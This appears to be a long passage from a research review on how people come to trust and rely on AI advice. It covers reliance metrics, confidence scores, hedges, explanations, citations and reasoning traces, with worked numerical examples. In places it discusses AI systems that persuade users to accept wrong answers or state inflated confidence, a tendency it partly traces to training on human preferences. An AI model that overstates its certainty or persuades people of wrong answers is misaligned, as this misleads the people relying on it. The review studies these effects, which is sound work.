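This was an easy test, because the participants only read about the systems and stated their intentions. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave the same 12 statements to 17 military aviators who had just used automation in a simulator. The automation could take over any of four tasks and was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators' trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation. They handed over fast-changing tasks more often, and were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. However, a study of 17 people could easily miss a modest link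 between trust and use.

In a search-and-rescue experiment, by contrast, Hartzler found that people showed trusting behaviour more often when they reported high trust. They rated their trust during the task, which may explain the difference, because a rating given at the end blends moments when the person trusted the automation with moments when they didn't. Researchers have also tried to estimate trust from the words people use, which avoids interrupting them. Measuring heart rate and similar signals doesn't interrupt people either, but Ranes and colleagues left these signals out because they reflect stress more than trust.

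*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys written for human teams or for automation may miss what is particular to teams of people and machines. Jian and colleagues' statements are about "the system" and don't cover how much the human members trust one another, which was also lower in the weaker drone crews. McNeese and colleagues instead adapted a 25-question survey of ability, integrity and benevolence from research on trust between people. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to choose a questionnaire that fits both their definition of trust and the team's work.

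Questionnaires of this kind can't measure calibration directly, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 and an accuracy of 80% are on different scales. Researchers often check instead whether trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust can pass this check and still be poorly calibrated. For example, someone who gives a nearly perfect system a low rating and a perfect one a slightly higher rating still undertrusts both.

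### Recording what people do

Behaviour is easier to compare with the AI's performance. The simplest measure is compliance, the share of the AI's recommendations that people follow. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two related measures:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI's ÷ decisions where the two first disagreed

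The agreement fraction includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction leaves these out, so it is a better measure of influence. Neither depends on whether the AI was right, so an AI that persuaded people to accept wrong answers would score well on both.

Measures of appropriate reliance take correctness into account. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when either the person or the AI is right but not both:

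| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Researchers summarise these outcomes with two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows where the person switched to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows where the person kept their own right answer. When the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

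Suppose people and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, so one of them must be right each time. The AI is right on 70. One group of participants sees the AI's answers with message A, and another group sees them with message B.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right (out of 70) | 60 | 56 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (out of 30) | 20 | 6 |
| Switch fraction | 80% | 62% |
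| Relative AI reliance | 86% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 33% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 80 |

Under message A, people make 70 correct decisions, following good advice 60 times and resisting bad advice 10 times. Under message B, they make 80, following good advice 56 times and resisting bad advice 24 times. But reliance is lower under B, at 62 compared with 80, so a company that judged the messages by how often customers accepted the AI's answers would choose A, which leads to fewer correct decisions.

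People who saw message A also did no better than if they had followed the AI every time, which would have given 70 correct decisions. But they weren't choosing blindly, because following the AI in 80 randomly chosen cases would give only 62 correct decisions on average. Following it in 62 random cases would give about 55, far below the 80 that people reached with message B. Most of the benefit of message B therefore comes from when people followed the AI, since relying on it less would not have produced that benefit by itself.

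Whether message B is better also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Compared with message A, it prevents 14 cases of following bad advice but adds four of rejecting good advice. Message A is better if rejecting good advice is more than 3.5 times as harmful as following bad advice, which could be true if the AI's right answers were mostly warnings of a dangerous fault.

Researchers have to pool many participants to estimate these rates. Suppose one person answers 20 questions with an AI that gets four of them wrong. If that person is right three-quarters of the time and errs independently of the AI, only about three questions will test whether they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

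Studies also count overreliance in different ways. About ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older method, which counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's. This includes mistakes the AI didn't cause, because some people had already given the same answer before seeing the AI's. So two papers that both report 30% overreliance may have measured different things.

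### What the field studies, and where results conflict

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments and other empirical studies of human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025. The studies examined performance most often, followed by trust, and then explanations and transparency. Many took place in general workplace or team settings, and others in games, aviation, the military, emergency response and healthcare. The review finds a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes. It did not grade the quality of individual studies, so it is more useful for seeing what has been studied than for judging the findings. It also describes an earlier review by Duan and colleagues, which examined how studies define and measure trust in AI teammates and categorised the factors that affect it. Prominent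 factors included features of the AI itself, such as its reliability and transparency.

Results on how to improve trust are mixed. Most of the papers on transparency that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed supported the idea that it helps people trust appropriately. Raees and Papangelis, who looked only at studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, counted seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. The two reviews also seem to disagree about whether showing uncertainty helps. Mehrotra and colleagues cite work in which it improved appropriate trust, while Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

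Studies conflict partly because they measure different outcomes. A message can bring people's trust closer to the AI's reliability without improving their decisions, because they may not know enough to do better when the AI is likely to be wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues report that in one study of confidence scores, whether decisions improved depended on what people could contribute. In another study, a design that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, but people and AI together still performed worse than the AI alone. Whether the design succeeded depends on whether the aim was to stop people accepting wrong answers or to get as many right answers as possible.

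The studies also differ in what they call a team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team members depended on each other, divided the work and communicated, and found five types of team. Some papers studied a person and a face-recognition system deciding whom to let into a building, while others studied drone crews. A message that helps a guard decide whether to accept a match may not help a photographer who needs to know when the drone will arrive. Hughes and Habli therefore doubt that findings from one type of team apply to another.

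### How far the results carry over

Trust involves vulnerability, but participants in these experiments are rarely vulnerable. Of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 46% represented risk with points that people could win or lose, and 22% used performance bonuses. Only one used an inherently hazardous task, taking apart vehicle batteries. Mehrotra and colleagues question whether people in studies with no consequences show trust at all. Researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm to make an experiment realistic, but they can run studies where people already do demanding work.

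The participants often differ from the people who will use the systems. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. An online worker who is paid to judge a medical image for the first time has little knowledge to check the AI's answer against, whereas a radiologist can draw on years of cases. Perhaps only the radiologist could act on a message such as "check the edge of the lesion".

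Most studies are also short. A third of those in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measured trust only once. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers and found that they concentrated on roles and coordination within existing teams, with much less on how teams form or improve over the long term. A message that works on the first day may stop working once people have seen it 500 times. Hedges may become more useful over time, since people may need weeks of feedback to learn how often an AI is right when it hedges.

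Experiments have often used a scripted or weak AI. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated one. This lets researchers control the AI's mistakes, but the script may include mistakes in cases that a real system would have handled well. People who work with a real AI can learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, which isn't possible with an AI whose errors follow no pattern.

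The language models of 2026 are far more capable than most of these systems, and this can change which message is better even if people respond as before. Suppose the AI in the worked example improves until it is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, and people still follow its right and wrong answers at the same rates. Message A now leads to about 83 correct decisions and message B to 80, so A is now better instead of B. Following the AI every time would lead to 95. At these rates, message B is better only when the AI is right in fewer than about 89% of disagreements.

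People's responses will probably change too. When errors are rare, people get little practice at spotting them, and the errors that remain may be in answers that few users could check.

The measures also don't fit much of what current models produce. Tielman and colleagues note that agreement and switching only make sense when there is a single choice to accept or reject and a clear right answer. Someone who receives a long program or a research report may keep some parts, rewrite others and discover a mistake weeks later. Researchers could plant errors in such work and count how many of them people find, though this would only cover the kinds of error they thought to plant.

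The most useful figures from an older study for someone designing messages for a current model are how often people followed the AI's advice when it was right and how often they followed it when it was wrong. The designer can combine these rates with their own system's accuracy, as in the example, and then check the rates with their own users. The study's overall gain or loss in correct decisions applies only to an AI that was wrong about as often as the one in the study.

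## Confidence and uncertainty

People need some way to tell when an AI is right or wrong, so they know whether to follow or overrule it. An obvious way is for the AI to state how sure it is of each answer.

### Ways to convey confidence

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot when to prune a plum tree. The chatbot could convey its confidence in several forms:

- a number: "Midsummer (85% confident)"
- a verbal hedge: "I'm not certain, but I think midsummer"
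- a statement of strengths and weaknesses: "I'm usually right about fruit trees, but I often get dates wrong for the southern hemisphere"
- an abstention: "I can't answer that reliably"

Designers can also show a confidence number as a bar or as shading behind the text. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long chatbot answers, suggests that expressing uncertainty in words suits chatbots particularly well, because people already use language to ask questions and interpret the answers.

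Similar expressions of confidence can have very different effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks exact. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several people switched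 between interpretations during the interview.

A statement of an AI's strengths and weaknesses can help with many questions at once, including ones the user hasn't asked yet. But the user has to work out which questions it applies to, and a gardener in Chile may not realize that a warning about dates applies to a question about pruning.

An assistant that declines to answer gives the user nothing to misjudge, but the user may lose a useful answer. If the assistant in the earlier Bayesian example had declined whenever it hedged, it would have withheld 80 right answers along with 120 wrong ones. Users who could answer most of those questions themselves wouldn't miss its answers, but users with no other source of help might prefer a doubtful answer to none, unless a wrong one could do serious harm.

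### What makes a score calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. Of 200 answers with a score of 70%, for example, about 140 should be right. In symbols, for every score *c* that the AI gives,

*P*(answer is right | score = *c*) = *c*

This is a property of the AI's messages, whereas trust calibration also depends on how people read them.

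Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how far scores depart from this standard. They group answers with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all answers. Suppose an AI gives 60 answers a score of 90% and gets 45 of them right (75%). It gives another 40 answers a score of 60% and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

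A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between answers. If an AI is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the score is no better than the polished prose in the Bayesian example at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure how well a score does this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

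### What an inflated score costs

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer but is right only 70% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time, and knows it, compares 90% with 80% and follows the model. Over 100 questions, that person gets 70 right instead of 80.

If a person answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, a model answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 38 questions. The person will be right on about 24 of those and the model on 14, so a person who always defers to the model will get ten fewer right. An accurate confidence score of 70% would have given the person reason to keep their own answers. A score that is too low also does harm, because if the model were right 90% of the time but reported 70%, the same person would ignore it and get 80 right instead of 90.

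In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to inflated confidence scores from an AI model. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, most with help from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its confidence score for each one. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that four had suitably low scores and four had misleadingly high ones.

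Confidence scores roughly doubled the odds that participants would follow a right prediction, compared with seeing predictions alone. Low scores cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 40%. But participants were responding sensibly to the scores, so a high score misled them when the prediction was wrong, nearly tripling the odds that they would follow it.

Another group saw an assessment of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict where the first one would go wrong. It sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw the main model's accuracy for people like the one they were considering, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. These participants also followed more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones with low confidence scores. They followed fewer of the overconfident errors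 than the confidence group did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish that describing strengths and weaknesses works better than giving a confidence score. The description it tested was also rather limited. The second model could have shown which characteristics went with errors, but the researchers worried that this would overwhelm people and displayed only a percentage. So a participant could learn that the model did badly on a certain kind of person, but not which kind.

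A fourth group learned only that the model was right 80% of the time overall. This raised their odds of following it by about 30%, but there was no sign that they got better at spotting its mistakes.

### Why calibrated trust may not improve decisions

Research on confidence displays began well before chatbots. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported an experiment with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

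Which likelihood the display gives also matters. In 2020, Na Du, Kevin Huang and Jessie Yang gave 60 people an imperfect threat detector in a simulated surveillance task. People used the detector more appropriately, and scored higher, when they knew how often its alarms and all-clears were right, or how often it was right overall. They did worse when they knew its hit rate (the share of threats it catches) and its correct rejection rate (the share of safe scenes it clears).

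A detector's accuracy rates can mislead people about how much to trust its alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of threats and clears 90% of safe scenes, and 100 of 1,000 scenes contain a threat. It raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only half of its alarms are correct. Someone who has heard both 90% figures may well treat an alarm as 90% certain.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) complicates the impression from these studies that displaying confidence leads fairly directly to better decisions. Its 72 participants used a model to help predict whether people in old US census data earned more than $50,000. Some participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model would be right on similar people. Those who saw the score switched to the model's prediction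 more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence. The score also guided participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

The participants' trust had become better calibrated, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers attribute this to people having difficulty with the same cases as the model. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When its confidence was low, people had good reason to doubt its answer, but their own was even less likely to be right. They mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, so seeing the score could change few of their decisions.

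The following example compares two people using the same AI on 100 questions. The AI's calibrated score is high for half of the questions and low for the other half.

| | AI | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on high-score questions | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on low-score questions | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy if the person always follows the AI | n/a | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Overall accuracy if the person takes over on low scores | n/a | 70% | 82.5% |

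Ben gains ten percentage points by using the score because he is good at the questions the AI is more likely to get wrong. Anna is not as good at those questions, so her best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though she has the same information about it and can trust it to exactly the right degree. If she uses her own judgement when the score is low, she does slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by telling them each person's marital status, which the model didn't have. This information made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it.

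In Behzad and colleagues' similar task, people who saw confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the predictions, 78% for a group with no AI, and 80% for the model alone. Participants were nearly as accurate as the model to begin with, so they probably had more to contribute. The gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers tested for a significant difference only between the group that saw confidence scores and the group with no AI, which they had recruited separately.

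A score can also be useful to someone like Anna if she has an option besides her own answer and the AI's. She may be able to look up the answer, ask a colleague or put off the decision, and she can use a low score to judge when that is worth the trouble. Many experiments rule this out by making people choose between the two answers.

### What readers think a language model knows

A language model that writes "The answer is B" has internally assigned a probability to each option. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these internal probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's words. Across the main experiments, 301 participants each read the answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o gave to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

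The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' ordinary explanations evidently left out information about reliability that was present in their internal probabilities.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at spotting errors. The researchers generated long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with bare statements. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54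 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is chance.

Wording could convey some of the missing information. Readers gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". The researchers then simulated an assistant that chose among these phrases according to its internal probability, by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match that probability. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

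Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, for the same reason as in the census task. Participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. The researchers matched the hedges afterwards, so no participant used an assistant with well-matched hedges, and the experiment didn't test whether people would learn to use such hedges over time.

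Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may explain why models sound more confident than their internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Asking a model for its confidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whether their explanations were good or bad.

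### When hedges help

An AI could make people more careful by hedging at random. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance and Trust*. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that got only four right, and they could use any other source. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, and the researchers varied at random which ones did. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw general ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

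| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with general hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on either measure. People who saw them caught more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, even though hedged and unhedged answers were equally likely to be wrong. This was probably because people could check the answers. Those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also more accurate on the unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system.

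That wariness was valuable because the AI was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same improvement on wrong answers would add less than one percentage point to overall accuracy, and users would see unnecessary hedges on many right answers. First-person hedges also made people want to use the system less. People with no AI did best, so the hedges reduced the harm from the AI's errors but did not make the AI worth using.

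Where an AI places its hedges matters much more when people can't check its answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one out. The person can't see which piece the AI chose. The 210 participants took the describer's role and judged whether the AI had picked correctly. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones at all.

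The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge only to messages about wrong choices. Participants now accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Both additions helped, but the hedges contributed more. These hedges were unrealistically accurate because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When they instead placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUC of only about 0.55, the hedges could do more harm than good, and people deferred to them without making better decisions.

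Models also seldom express uncertainty unprompted. Poelitz and colleagues tested newer models than Steyvers and colleagues did, including GPT-5. When the researchers separately asked a model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its estimates were appropriately less certain when the instructions were vaguer. But during the game, the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. A clarifying question is often better than a hedge here, because the person can supply the information the AI lacks.

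A long answer can mix well-known facts with guesses, which suggests marking the uncertain parts separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, followed up Kim and colleagues' experiment by showing 192 people uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate than having no display, and two had side effects that the designers wouldn't have wanted:

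- Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.
- Showing uncertainty for each step reduced the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56% to 32%. It also reduced web searches. People may have felt that the display had done the checking for them.

The quality of the scores may explain part of this. The researchers used typical model estimates, which are often overconfident, and did not select for good ones. The word-level scores also measured how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model can give "doctor" a low score only because "physician" would also fit, and give a false date a high score.

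Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people who read a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels, percentages and wording had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Confidence displays may therefore matter most where people rarely learn this, as with a medical answer that nobody checks. In interviews, people said they could forgive low confidence in a right answer, but that high confidence in a wrong one would seriously damage their trust.

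### Choosing whether to let the AI answer

In the studies so far, people mostly saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. When people delegate, they have to decide before seeing an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents that other participants had built. Each human team chose two agents to play with.

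In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question with an answer. A team that answered wrongly could lose points and be barred from answering that question again. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and one did so after an agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

The researchers estimate that muting their agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and that those teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They usually muted too late, after the agent had already lost them points. When they muted too early, it was by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game.

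A muted agent could still make suggestions in the other part of the game, where people gave their own answer first and then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation. A team could therefore distrust an agent's judgement about when to interrupt and still use its knowledge. Lee and See recommend this kind of functional specificity.

Teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59% accuracy, and always picking the better one would have given 78%. The questions suited this kind of teamwork because their writers designed them so that people and AI would struggle with different things.

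The confidence scores contributed very little to this success. Teams cited them in only 2.2% of the decisions where they revised an answer, and those decisions were right 52% of the time. The scores were hard to compare, partly because they came from different systems. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. If one agent's scores run 20 points too high and another's are accurate, the higher score often goes with the worse answer. Anyone comparing scores from several AI systems needs them on a common scale, or a record of how often each system is right at a given score.

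The players had to learn that record from experience. When the two agents disagreed, teams went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the rounds. Practice may not explain all of this improvement, because the rounds covered different topics and the agents' confidence scores weren't randomly assigned. The players also found out after each question whether they had been right, which chatbot users seldom do.

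## Explanations, sources and visible reasoning

A confidence score shows how likely an answer is to be right, but not the reasons to believe it. Language models usually give reasons too, and many link to sources or show the reasoning they wrote before answering.

### Two ways an explanation can work

Suppose a customer asks an AI how many floorboards they need to cover a room 4.5 metres wide with boards 30 centimetres wide. The AI answers "16", which is one too many, and the customer has no particular reason to doubt it. If the AI adds "because 4.8 metres divided by 30 centimetres is 16", the customer can check the explanation and see that the AI used the wrong width.

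The same explanation can also signal competence. A customer who skips the calculation may still be reassured that the AI did one. Liao and Sundar describe this as the explainability heuristic, which works no matter what the explanation contains.

People may use an AI's explanations to check its answers, or they may treat them as signs of competence. Both accounts predict that explanations will make people more willing to accept right answers. People who use explanations to check should also accept fewer wrong answers, while those who treat them as signs of competence should accept more, because the AI explains its wrong answers too. The presence of an explanation therefore doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though a mistake in it can.

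The same explanation can help some people notice that an answer is wrong and convince others that it is right. Imagine that 60 of 100 people would accept a certain wrong answer without an explanation. With an explanation, 15 of those 60 find the mistake, but 20 of the other 40 are now convinced. Acceptance rises to 65, although the explanation helped 15 people. Experiments usually measure only this net effect.

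### Early evidence on wrong advice

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, so an explanation can raise them even if nobody reads it.

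Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. In studies with 1,626 people, participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

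On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, their accuracy was 89%, and when they also saw an explanation of its answer, it was 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if people took explanations as signs of competence.

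The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanation did about five percentage points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, about 5% of those from people who had seen explanations mentioned doing so, and another 9% mentioned using them to read faster. Skimming the highlighted words is risky when they favour the AI's answer, because the reader may miss a sentence that supports a different answer.

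Some participants therefore also saw evidence for the AI's second choice, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. Showing it only when confidence was low made people agree less with the AI's doubtful answers, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions. They still had to find the right answer themselves, which also limits the value of confidence scores.

### Explanations and sources from language models

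A language model can write a much fuller explanation than highlighted words provide. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

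| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

In the first column, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as we would expect if people were checking the answers.

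But participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. The sources were also all real and mostly accurate, so the results provide little evidence about broken or irrelevant links.

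Whether sources should replace explanations or accompany them depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, participants were right 53% of the time with sources alone and 52% with both. If people kept agreeing at the same rates with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be right 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with both. At these rates, people would do better with sources alone only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, though the rates would probably differ with less misleading questions.

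Some participants did read the explanations closely. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways.

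Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask one 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the easiest ways to discover a mistake, so although an explanation can help people check an answer, one that satisfies them can also make them less likely to find the error.

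### Citations that few people open

A citation can reassure someone who never looks at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

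Citations raised trust in an answer even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could check a citation by holding the mouse over it to see the web address, but they did so for fewer than 10% of answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations (7.6 compared with 7.7), so a brief look was apparently enough to remove the trust that random citations had added. People also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, either because checking made them doubtful or because they checked answers they already doubted.

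An AI can gain some of a source's authority by mentioning it without linking to it. It might write "According to the agency's official notice, applications close on Friday", which sounds checkable but leaves the user to find the notice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for such language in 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a written web address. The share with links may be higher, because saved conversations don't always preserve the sources a chatbot displayed.

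Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. That is more scrutiny than the experiments might suggest, but the figure includes questions such as "Are you sure?", where the user only asks the AI to confirm its own answer. The records also don't show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, so we can't tell from them how often people checked an answer against independent evidence.

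Making evidence easier to find may not be enough to change how much people rely on an AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about academic research that showed an answer's claims next to the evidence for them. It reports that the interface lowered people's trust but didn't change how much they relied on the answers. The researchers think comparing each claim with its source took more effort than it seemed to be worth during a short study.

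Skipping such checks can be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take an hour to put right. Even a check that caught every error would save only three minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes five minutes. As AI systems become more accurate, fewer checks will be worth the time, except where a mistake would have serious consequences. Designers can make more checks worthwhile by making them quicker, for example by linking to the exact sentence that supports a claim instead of a 40-page report.

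### Showing the model's reasoning

Many language models write out a long series of steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Reading this text might seem the most direct way for people to check the AI's work.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they had the background to follow an explanation, but they could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards.

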